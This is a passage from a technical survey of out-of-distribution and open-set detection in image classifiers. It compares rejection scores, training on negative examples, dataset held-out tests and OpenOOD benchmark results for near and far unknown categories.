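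Li and colleagues found high error rates in language too. They tested a version of the language model BART that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. On sentence pairs from image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96%, about what a random score would give. But caption pairs fall into the same three classes, so this is covariate shift, and a system may be right to accept them. On pairs adapted from a question-answering task, where rejection makes more sense, FPR95 was 83% to 88%.

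### Distances between features

Other scores ignore the logits and look at the features, usually those just before the final layer. The Mahalanobis score works as follows.

1. For each known class, the builders average the features of its training images.
2. They measure how widely the features spread around these averages in each direction, and how they vary together. This gives a covariance matrix, Σ.
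3. For a new input with features z, they compute the squared distance to each class average μ_c, in units of that spread, and keep the smallest:

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, a departure of 5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while a departure of 1 in the second adds 4. The score therefore gives little weight to movement in directions where known inputs vary a lot.

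A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from the new input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, without using class averages. The builders choose k. Both scores test whether the input's features are far from those seen in training.

A network's features may not separate unknown categories from known ones, even when it classifies the known ones accurately. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training didn't require the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without them.

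This loss of information can be extreme when all the known classes share one visual style, as tissue slides or satellite images do. The cues that distinguish tissue slides from other images are the same in every class, so they don't help the classifier tell the classes apart. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) examined eight such collections. In six of them, the features effectively varied in roughly as many directions as there were classes, out of 2,048 dimensions. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, had the opposite weakness. Its features gave an FPR95 of 1.09% for images from other domains, but 81.21% for new classes within the same domain. Training the specialised classifiers to retain some of DINOv2's information about domains cut their FPR95 on images from other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the distance score.

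### What an oracle can find in the same features

A distance score can fail because the features lack the information needed to distinguish known from unknown inputs, or because the score uses that information poorly. Researchers can tell which by training a classifier, called an oracle, on the features of both known and unknown inputs. No real detector for unknown unknowns could have such training data. If the oracle performs well and the distance score performs badly, the features contain useful information that the score does not capture.

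Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, ran this test on two collections of small photographs. The last column comes from a network that had also learned the unknown classes.

| Collection | Known and unknown classes | Maximum logit, AUROC | Oracle on the same features | Oracle on features that also cover the unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
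| CIFAR-100 | 80 and 20 | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, poor scoring accounts for more of the shortfall than poor features. On CIFAR-100, even the most generous oracle scores far below 1. By Garrepalli's reasoning, the cause would be the network's design or a lack of information in the images. Two classical outlier detectors, which look for points that are easy to isolate or far from their neighbours, had AUROCs of only 0.51 and 0.44 on the ordinary CIFAR-100 features. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unknown images tended to look more typical to the detector than the known ones.

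Li and colleagues used a linear oracle on four networks trained on ImageNet's classes and divided the Mahalanobis score's errors into several parts. One part came from indistinguishable features, because even the oracle couldn't clearly separate difficult unknown inputs from known ones. Another part came from irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance because they vary for reasons unrelated to whether the input is known. Keeping only the most useful directions for a given set of unknowns raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

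An operator can't make that selection without examples of the unknowns. For one of the networks, it also didn't transfer to other unknowns. The 32 directions that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at rejecting textures and nature photographs. Two refined scores designed to discount irrelevant directions using only known data gave little or no improvement on vision transformers.

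Li and colleagues call 1 minus the oracle's AUROC an "irreducible error". That name is too strong, because a linear oracle can separate the groups only with a flat boundary. If known classes surround the unknowns in feature space, a flat boundary can't isolate the unknowns, but a distance score might. The figure also applies only to one network's features, and a different network may have learned better ones.

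### Combining scores and averaging over models

Hybrid scores use both outputs and features. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the features of known classes vary, and converts this amount into an extra logit that is compared with the known-class logits. The score therefore reflects how unusual the features are relative to how well the input matches a known class.

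Combining evidence from features and logits should help when the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested a simple hybrid that rescales the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability and adds them. It improved the rejection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat the simpler scores either. A hybrid can't separate the dogs from the cats where their features overlap, because the network computes its logits from those same features.

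Ensembles and Bayesian methods change the model instead. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks whose predictions the system averages. A Bayesian method averages over a probability distribution of possible parameter values. Both allow a distinction between two kinds of doubt. If every network gives a picture a 50% probability of being a cat, they agree that it is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. If half of them say 99% cat and the other half 99% dog, the average is again 50%, but the doubt now comes from disagreement between the models, which is called epistemic uncertainty. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is,

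$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average } H(\text{each prediction}) + \text{epistemic uncertainty}$$

When the models disagree in this way, the total is 1 bit, of which 0.08 is aleatoric and 0.92 epistemic.

Epistemic uncertainty measures how much the models that fit the training data differ in their predictions among known labels, such as cat and dog. It seems suited to detecting unknown categories because it should grow where the training data run out. But as builders add photographs of cats and dogs, fewer models fit them all, and in the limit only one remains. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero for every input, including aeroplanes, even though aeroplanes are as likely to appear as before.

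Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a Bayesian final layer that sorted ImageNet features into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network. The argument assumes that enough known data will determine every parameter. If some feature is always zero for cats and dogs, more photographs of them can't determine its weight, and the models' predictions can still differ on an aeroplane that activates it. How often trained networks keep such features has to be tested, and the dogs among the cats suggest that builders shouldn't count on it.

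### Likelihood under a model of known inputs

A generative model learns p(x), the probability density of known inputs, without needing class labels. The system can then reject inputs with low density. Density measures how common similar inputs are among known inputs, which seems more relevant to rejection but isn't enough on its own. As in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the decision should depend on how p(x) compares with the density of unknown inputs at x. Suppose known inputs come from N(0, 1) and unknown inputs from N(2, 1), with equal numbers of each. The values 1.5 and −1.5 have the same density among known inputs, but the probability of being unknown is 73% at 1.5 and 0.7% at −1.5.

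Li and colleagues use these two distributions to show that a better model of known inputs can be worse at detecting unknown ones. A generative model centred at 0 fits the known data perfectly, and rejecting low-density inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the centre far to the left makes the fit much worse but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because the density now falls steadily as x rises, which is the right order for separating these particular unknowns from the known inputs.

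The same conflict appeared in trained models. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each ImageNet class in feature space, then made the fit worse on purpose by simplifying the covariance. Each simplification improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. In a family of generative models trained on celebrity photographs, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved and then worsened as likelihood improved. A diffusion model (the kind behind many image generators) detected nature photographs reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never training on them.

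Density also depends on details that may be irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection covering 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, a model that tracks breeds will assign any given dog a density 100 times lower than any given cat, a difference that doesn't help to detect an aeroplane.

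Researchers disagree about why generative models sometimes give unknown images a higher density than known ones. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes this to errors in estimating p(x), not to unknowns that truly occupy high-density regions. Better estimation would remove those errors, but it wouldn't help with the two values at 1.5 and −1.5, where p(x) is already exact.

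### Missing familiar features

The maximum logit often does better than more elaborate scores. In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) suggests that the familiarity hypothesis, which he and Guyer put forward in 2022, explains this. The hypothesis is that networks detect the absence of what is familiar in an image rather than the presence of what is new.

A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the "dog" logit is 2 × snout + 1.5 × fur + 1 × floppy ears, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A fully visible dog scores 4.5. An aeroplane whose nose activates the snout feature scores 2, so a threshold of 3 rejects it. The aeroplane's wings do not affect that decision, because no feature represents them.

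To test the idea, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in each photograph and recorded which features changed, to identify those that respond to the object and not to its background. They then split the maximum logit of each unknown image into contributions from different kinds of feature. Features that respond to the presence of an object and raise the logit dominated. Vision transformers gave similar results.

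The hypothesis also helps explain why the classical outlier detectors did so badly on Garrepalli's features. Training pulls known classes away from the centre of the feature space. Most unknown images activate few features and stay near the centre, so detectors that look for distant points miss them. Dietterich calls these images "inliers". Other unknown images overlap with a known class in the feature space, so no score based on those features can distinguish them from that class.

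If the hypothesis is right, a detector that relies on familiarity will make predictable mistakes. In the invented example, a dog with wings still scores 4.5, so the system accepts it as an ordinary dog. Dietterich makes the same point with a winged elephant. A real dog hidden behind a sofa except for its ears scores 1, so the system wrongly rejects it. Such a detector will also accept, with high confidence, new categories that share many features with a known class, a problem that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

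### Red ink and black ink

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a bias that at first seems to contradict this. They trained classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones on images without pen marks or colour charts, then tested whether detectors would reject images with them. Most detectors were better at rejecting images when the marks were similar in colour to the lesions. The Mahalanobis score, for example, had a much higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

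The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on 7 benchmarks. On the skin images, AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones when scores used the network's internal features, and 1.5 points lower when they relied mainly on its outputs.

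Red and black marks might differ in more than colour, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally and kept their texture. The drop remained for most methods. They also trained some networks to recognise an enlarged heart in ordinary chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and others on copies where it looked dark. The first group was better at detecting bright squares added to the image, and the second was better at detecting dark ones.

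Under the familiarity hypothesis, an input that resembles something known is harder to reject, whereas here an addition that resembles something known is easier to detect. But the lesion is still in the picture, so most of the familiar features are still active. Black ink then hardly changes the score, like the wings on the dog, while red ink may disturb the features that the network uses for lesions.

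That explanation is probably incomplete. Anthony and colleagues found that the network's features did vary with the colour of the marks, mostly in directions where known images also vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives those directions little weight, as in the example with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, so it discards some of the colour information that the features contain. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several feature-based scores, whereas varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects.

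A detector can show only a small drop and still perform poorly. On the colour charts, no output-based method exceeded an AUROC of 0.77 for either group of colours, while the best feature-based method scored above 0.95 for both. The study also provides little evidence on new categories, because most of the tests added marks to images of known classes, and the two benchmarks that treated ink as a new type of manufacturing defect had only 16 and 18 such images. The study left out large pretrained models because their training data might have included the test images.

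### How much the wrong question matters

Li and colleagues describe using classifiers trained on known data to detect unknowns as "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Their experiments support the first part of this claim, since none of these scores measures whether an input belongs to a new category. The scores can still be evidence that it does, just as a fever is evidence of infection.

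At a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, a random score would reject 5% of unknowns. The maximum softmax probability rejected an average of 33.5% across the 14 models and three sets of unknowns, which is nearly seven times the random rate but still a weak safeguard.

Larger pretraining strengthens the proxy considerably. Using the maximum logit as the score, a small network trained only on ImageNet accepted 84.6% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, while the largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million images, accepted 44.8%. Broader training can lead a network to learn features that its eventual task doesn't need. Dietterich expects a model of this kind to represent a Onewheel, a single-wheeled electric board, well enough to separate it from known vehicles even if nobody has labelled one.

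Some of the gain may arise because some models have already trained on the categories counted as unknown in the test. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection generally improved with classification accuracy, but it jumped for some models whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

Scaling up hadn't closed the gap either. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle still had an error (1 minus AUROC) of over 5% with the largest DINOv2 model. In more than one in twenty randomly chosen pairs of a known and an unknown image, it would rank the unknown one as more familiar. The best practical score did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features.

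Li and colleagues recommend methods that try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. For unknown unknowns, that probability depends on the density of inputs for which builders by definition have no data. Adding an "other" class supplies some data, but in their test it worked only for unknowns similar to that class's training examples. Any replacement for current scores will therefore also need a proxy or an assumption. Current scores are often poor proxies, and how poor depends on the unknowns. More photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks would not necessarily have helped the three-class network to reject dogs, whereas training it on a wider range of animals might have.

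## Foreseen and unforeseen categories compared directly

Researchers call known unknowns "negatives" when builders use them to train a system. A network trained on negatives gets better at rejecting new pictures of the same things. Testing that network on new images of both collected and uncollected things is the cleanest way to measure how much the training also helps it reject things that nobody collected.

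### Three ways to train on negatives

One long-established method adds an "other" class, giving the network K + 1 outputs instead of K. Training minimises −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct label, which is "other" for a negative. Object detectors commonly handle background this way. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) object that this method requires the features of all negatives to lie in one region of feature space, even though the negatives for a cat-and-dog classifier might include a rabbit and an empty sofa, which have little in common.

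Their alternative, the entropic open-set loss, keeps the original K outputs and changes the target for negatives:

$$L(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_c & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative} \end{cases}$$

The loss for a negative is lowest when all the known classes have the same probability. With two classes, a sofa labelled "dog" with 95% probability has a loss of 1.52, and a sofa given 50% for each class has a loss of 0.69. After training, an ordinary threshold on the maximum softmax probability should reject the sofa. Dhamija and colleagues show that the loss also strengthens the tendency of unknown inputs to activate features only weakly. A variant, the Objectosphere loss, also penalises long feature vectors for negatives and short ones for known inputs.

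Outlier exposure, the third method, adds a term for outliers to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = \text{average}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_c\right] + \alpha \cdot \text{average}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k\right]$$

The second bracket is the entropic loss for a negative, so the two methods differ mainly in the weight α. The choice of negatives probably matters more than the choice of method.

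Early results on simple images were encouraging. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with and without handwritten letters as negatives, and tested it on Devanagari characters. With the threshold set to accept 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly labelled 8% of the digits when trained without negatives, 75% with an "other" class and 96% with the entropic loss.

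Photographs were harder. The researchers used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as known classes, half of the category groups in CIFAR-100 as negatives, and the other half as unknowns. The same measure gave 23%, 34% and 35%. When the unknowns were photographs of house numbers, the entropic loss did slightly worse than using no negatives (43% against 46%). These tests didn't include new images of the negative classes, so they can't be used to compare foreseen and unforeseen categories.

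### One network, new images of both kinds

In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) designed a test that can compare foreseen and unforeseen categories directly. They divided ImageNet's classes into known, negative and unknown groups in three different ways, which they call protocols.

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
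|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 dog classes | 67 classes of other four-legged animals | 166 classes of things that are not animals |
| 2 | 30 classes of hunting dog | 31 other classes of hunting dog | 55 classes of other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 classes of animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same broad groups | 164 classes from the same broad groups |

The network trains only on known and negative classes, and the test uses 50 new images from every known, negative and unknown class. In their first experiments, Palechor and colleagues found that training on negatives made the network much better at rejecting new images of the negative classes, but in protocols 2 and 3 it did not clearly help with unknown classes.

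*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 15 combinations of training method and score. The table gives the results for the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. The last two columns show the share of known images that the network accepts and labels correctly when the threshold lets through 10% of the negatives, or 10% of the unknowns.

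| Protocol | Training | AUROC, negatives | AUROC, unknowns | Correct at 10% of negatives | Correct at 10% of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no negatives | 0.781 | 0.881 | 44% | 55% |
| 1 | "other" class | 0.957 | 0.888 | 62% | 55% |
| 1 | entropic loss | 0.993 | 0.966 | 68% | 67% |
| 2 | no negatives | 0.702 | 0.773 | 34% | 44% |
| 2 | "other" class | 0.865 | 0.762 | 47% | 40% |
| 2 | entropic loss | 0.918 | 0.818 | 61% | 48% |
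| 3 | no negatives | 0.736 | 0.801 | 43% | 54% |
| 3 | "other" class | 0.839 | 0.810 | 56% | 55% |
| 3 | entropic loss | 0.912 | 0.834 | 66% | 57% |

The rows without negatives are the control, because that network was trained on neither group. Any difference between its two AUROCs must therefore come from the images themselves. In protocol 2, the negatives were harder to reject than the unknowns, with an AUROC of 0.702 against 0.773. This makes sense, since the negatives are hunting dogs like the known classes, while the unknowns are other four-legged animals.

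Training on negatives reversed the order. With an "other" class, the AUROC in protocol 2 rose to 0.865 for negatives and fell to 0.762 for unknowns. With the entropic loss, it rose to 0.918 for negatives and 0.818 for unknowns. The test images hadn't changed, so the reversal comes from exposure to negatives during training. The control rules out the explanation that the unknown classes simply look more like the known ones.

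Unknown unknowns are harder to reject than known unknowns, once we allow for how hard the images are to begin with. In protocol 2, the AUROC was 0.070 higher for unknown unknowns without the entropic loss, but 0.100 higher for known unknowns with it, a swing of 0.17. The swings in protocols 1 and 3 were 0.13 and 0.14.

The share of image pairs that the score puts in the wrong order is 1 minus the AUROC. In protocol 2, the entropic loss removed 72% of these errors for negatives but only 20% for unknowns. Protocol 3 was similar, at 67% and 17%. In protocol 1, where the system knows dogs and the unknowns are things like vehicles and food, the figures were 97% and 71%. Training on negatives therefore helped a lot against unknowns far from the known classes but only a little against nearer ones.

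### What happens at a strict threshold

Many applications can't tolerate accepting one unwanted input in ten. When the threshold in protocol 2 let through only 1% of negatives, the entropic network accepted and correctly labelled 36% of known images. When the threshold let through 1% of unknowns, that figure was 23%, compared with 19% for the network trained without negatives and 15% for the one with an "other" class. Without rejection, each of these networks labels about two thirds of known images correctly, so limiting unknown acceptance to 1% means rejecting most of the known images they would otherwise label correctly.

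In protocols 2 and 3, no threshold on the softmax probability could reduce the share of unknown images accepted to 0.1%, because too many of them had a probability of 1 to the limit of numerical precision.

These figures also overstate how well the system would perform in use, because the threshold is set separately for each group of unwanted images. An operator would probably have to set it using the negatives. In protocol 2, the entropic network correctly labels 61% of known images at the threshold that accepts 10% of negatives, and 48% at the threshold that accepts 10% of unknowns. Since lowering the threshold can only let more known images through, the first threshold must be the lower of the two, and it must accept more than 10% of unknowns. The operator would expect 10% of unwanted images to get through, and the tuning data would not show that the rate for unknowns was higher.

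The choice of score can matter as much as the negatives. In protocol 2, when Bisgin and colleagues used the maximum logit instead of the softmax probability, the network trained without negatives had an AUROC of 0.852 on unknowns, the best of all 15 combinations. Switching to the entropic loss raised the AUROC on negatives from 0.732 to 0.924 but lowered it on unknowns to 0.829. This drop is small and may not hold elsewhere, since they tested only one network architecture. Even so, anyone choosing between these two networks by their results on negatives would have picked the one that did slightly worse on unknowns.

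Settings tuned on negatives can also work poorly on unknowns. Bisgin and colleagues used known and negative images to choose settings for the extreme value machine, a method based on how far an input is from other classes. In protocol 1, on top of the entropic network, it correctly labelled 18% of known images when it accepted 1% of negatives, but only 3% when it accepted 1% of unknowns. They suspect that the settings did not suit the unknown classes, which this protocol deliberately makes different from the negatives.

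Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison with six classifiers, using CIFAR-100 and two collections of faces. They measured the benefit of training on negatives first on a test that mixed new images of negative and unseen classes, then on unseen classes alone. The benefit was smaller on unseen classes alone, and training on negatives even made a nearest-neighbour classifier worse at 1% acceptance on CIFAR-100. Because the first test contains both kinds of unwanted input, the difference between the two results understates the difference between foreseen and unforeseen classes.

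### Holding out a whole dataset

Builders can also leave the network unchanged and fit only the detector to examples of unknowns. Researchers usually then test the detector on unseen images from the same dataset. This shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual images, but it may still have learned to recognise that one dataset.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the effect by holding out whole datasets. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet, with five datasets of unknowns, and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with six. They fitted a linear detector to each network's features twice, once letting it learn from half of the dataset that supplied the test images and once letting it learn only from the other datasets. They used the same test images both times.

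| Detector | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, ImageNet | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on other images from the test dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 | 5% | 26% |
| Fitted on the other datasets only | 0.917 | 0.747 | 35% | 80% |
| Not fitted on unknowns at all | 0.891 | 0.808 | 42% | 73% |

The detector in the bottom row compares the Mahalanobis score with the variance of the image's distances to all the class averages. A familiar image should be close to one class and much further from most others. On ImageNet, fitting the detector on other datasets improved modestly on this score. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted one, although the usual check would have shown an AUROC of 0.945.

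The FPR95 column shows that an operator of an ImageNet classifier who trusted the usual check would expect to accept 5% of unknown images but would accept 35% of those from a new source.

Lee and Kang attribute most of the apparent gain to "dataset identity". Suppose many pictures in one dataset of unknowns happen to lie close to the ImageNet class "honeycomb". A fitted detector can learn that closeness to "honeycomb" indicates an unknown. This rule works well on more pictures from that dataset but may be useless on other datasets.

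To test this explanation, they gave a linear detector an image's distances to all the class averages. One version listed the distances in a fixed order, so the detector could tell which class each belonged to. The other sorted the distances by size, which kept the values but hid their classes. Holding out the dataset lowered AUROC on ImageNet by 0.083 in the fixed-order version and by 0.031 in the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 0.168 and 0.068. AUROC fell more in the fixed-order version on all 17 networks.

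Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the pattern. Lee and Kang gave the detector 13 summary measurements of each ImageNet image and increased its parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The AUROC from the usual check rose from 0.921 to 0.934, but the AUROC on held-out datasets fell slightly from 0.902 to 0.898. The extra parameters helped only with the datasets the detector had trained on.

Geometry gives a formula for the loss. Let Δ be the displacement from the average known image to the average image in the test dataset, measured in units of the spread of the features. A linear detector fitted to that dataset points along Δ. One fitted to the other datasets points along their average displacement, at an angle θ to Δ. The difference in how well the two detectors separate the groups is then

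$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

If the displacement is 2 and the angle θ is 60°, the detector fitted to the test dataset separates the groups by 2 units and the other detector separates them by 1. With normally distributed scores, this lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. If all unknowns lay in the same direction from the known classes, θ would be zero and the AUROC would not fall. On the ImageNet networks, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

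Tuning a single constant was the exception. Lee and Kang used a score that adds the two distance measurements and tuned only the weight on the second, using the dataset that OpenOOD sets aside for tuning. The AUROC was 0.894 on ImageNet and 0.807 on CIFAR-100, and holding out datasets made practically no difference, because one number can encode little about which dataset an input comes from. But tuning the weight also gained almost nothing over the unfitted score, which combines the same two measurements without a constant.

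These results are weaker evidence about new categories than those from the ImageNet protocols. Two datasets can differ in cameras, image quality and cropping as well as subjects, so the detector may have partly learned photographic style. Bisgin and colleagues avoid this problem by taking all three groups from ImageNet. Their result is in the same direction as Lee and Kang's, so neither is likely to depend on a quirk of the test design.

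### Would broader negatives transfer better?

One objection is that the negatives were too narrow, and Li and colleagues give an example where this is clearly true. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class, and tested it on the remaining classes. It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. It would presumably have done better if the "other" class had included a few small animals.

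Lee and Kang's results partly support the reply. They varied the number of datasets used to fit the detector that takes distances in a fixed order. On ImageNet, its AUROC on a held-out dataset rose from 0.848 with one fitting dataset to 0.901 with four. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.670 with one to 0.761 with five, which is below the unfitted score of 0.808. Both scores were still rising when all the available datasets had been used, so a much larger collection might help more. But when the fitting included the test dataset, the same detector reached 0.984 on ImageNet and 0.930 on CIFAR-100.

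Similarity to the known categories matters as well as breadth. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained to reject letters also became better at rejecting photographs, but training it to reject photographs did not help it reject letters. Letters look like digits, so the network has to learn a tight boundary around the digits to exclude them. It can exclude photographs without learning much about digits because they look so different.

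This suggests choosing negatives close to the known classes, as Palechor and colleagues did. But the negatives in protocol 2 were very close to the known classes, and the benefit for other four-legged animals was still small. Protocol 3 had the most negative classes and the smallest proportional benefit. The protocols differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of using a broader set of negatives, but they show that neither closeness nor a hundred or so negative classes is enough by itself.

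Artificial negatives take less effort to obtain than real ones. Koch and colleagues made them by blending the features of images from two known classes and labelling the result as unknown. For the extreme value machine on CIFAR-100, these blends improved the rejection of unseen classes at least as much as real negatives did. Because a blend contains no information about any new category, negatives may help partly by tightening the boundaries of the known classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier, however, got worse until they discarded blends that fell too close to a known class.

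Training on broad negatives can also make a system less accurate on the categories it knows. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, which teaches the network to be unsure about outliers, in this case a varied collection of other photographs. The network got better at rejecting most of the new categories they tried, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. But it became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, when images of the known classes came from other collections or had added noise and blur.

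On ordinary images in the ImageNet protocols, the entropic loss changed accuracy on known classes by less than two percentage points in either direction. But a builder who checked only that figure could miss a larger drop in accuracy under covariate shift. For a camera that has to work in fog, that drop could outweigh the better rejection.

When broader negatives do help, the network may have learned something that applies to categories it has never seen, or the collection may simply include more of the test categories, as with the overlap in the first version of OpenOOD. Both are useful to an operator, since a larger collection leaves fewer categories unforeseen. But in the second case, the network gets no better at rejecting categories the collection still lacks.

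### How a test set stops being unknown

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) warned in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that evaluating a detector with only two datasets, one of known inputs and one of outliers, can give optimistic results, because the outliers in an application may not resemble the ones used in training. They proposed adding a third dataset, so that the test outliers come from a different source than the ones used to build the detector. Under this scheme, existing methods had low accuracy on realistic, high-dimensional images.

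A third dataset keeps the test categories unforeseen only while nobody uses the test results to make design decisions. Once the test is public, researchers can try several designs and publish the one that scores best. The test categories are then known unknowns, even if no detector has trained on the images. Lee and Kang point out that the datasets OpenOOD designates for tuning on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are also among its reported test sets.

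It is hard to say how much this inflates published scores. In Lee and Kang's experiments, choosing one constant on the test dataset itself, rather than on other datasets, raised AUROC by only 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100. Fitting a full linear detector the same way raised it by 0.07 and 0.20. Choosing among published methods uses far less information about the test images than fitting a linear detector does, so the inflation is probably closer to the smaller figures, but Lee and Kang didn't measure it.

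## Benchmarks in vision: how accurately unknown categories are rejected

A vision benchmark fixes the classifier, the known classes and the unknown images so that researchers can compare rejection scores under the same conditions. OpenOOD v1.5, a suite by Zhang and colleagues, offers four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the thousand classes of ImageNet, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

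1. The researchers take a classifier that someone has already trained on the known classes, usually a ResNet, which is a standard design of image network.
2. They compute a rejection score for test images of the known classes and for images from several other datasets, which serve as the unknowns.
3. They calculate AUROC and FPR95 for each of those datasets, then average over the near ones and over the far ones.

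| Known classes | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet (200 or 1,000 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. The CIFAR-100 test leaves out 2,502 near images and 1,305 far ones because of overlaps.

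OpenOOD sorts its ImageNet test sets into near and far unknowns by difficulty, so detectors score worse on the near ones by design. It sorts the CIFAR test sets by content, which did not guarantee that result.

### Current scores for near and far unknowns

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 existing scores with four variants of its own. None of the 15 requires retraining the classifier. The table shows the softmax baseline and the best result in each column; the best results may come from different methods.

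| Known classes | Unknowns | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, best | FPR95 (OpenOOD v1.5 definition), best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.880 | 0.908 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.907 | 0.952 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803 | 0.813 | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.778 | 0.887 | 41% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 0.833 | 0.848 | 54% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 0.901 | 0.951 | 22% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | near | 0.760 | 0.814 | 60% |
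| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | far | 0.852 | 0.965 | 17% |

The last column reverses ODIN's definition, so it shows false rejections. To catch 95% of near unknowns on ImageNet, the best score would also reject 60% of the images the classifier is meant to handle.

For far unknowns on ImageNet, the best score cuts the share of wrongly ordered image pairs from the softmax baseline's 14.8% to 3.5%. For near unknowns, the share falls only from 24.0% to 18.6% on ImageNet and from 19.7% to 18.7% on CIFAR-100. The baseline dates from 2016, so a decade of work on scores has mostly improved the rejection of far unknowns.

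No score is best on every benchmark. SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing the energy score, has the best AUROC for both near and far unknowns on the full ImageNet, but on far unknowns for CIFAR-10 it reaches only 0.864, worse than plain softmax. ASH, a related method that also drops some of the features, has an AUROC of 0.957 on far unknowns with the ImageNet ResNet but 0.446 with a Swin transformer, which is worse than guessing. The best near result on ImageNet comes from that transformer with one of the new scores, but its 0.830 is only slightly better than the ResNet's 0.814.

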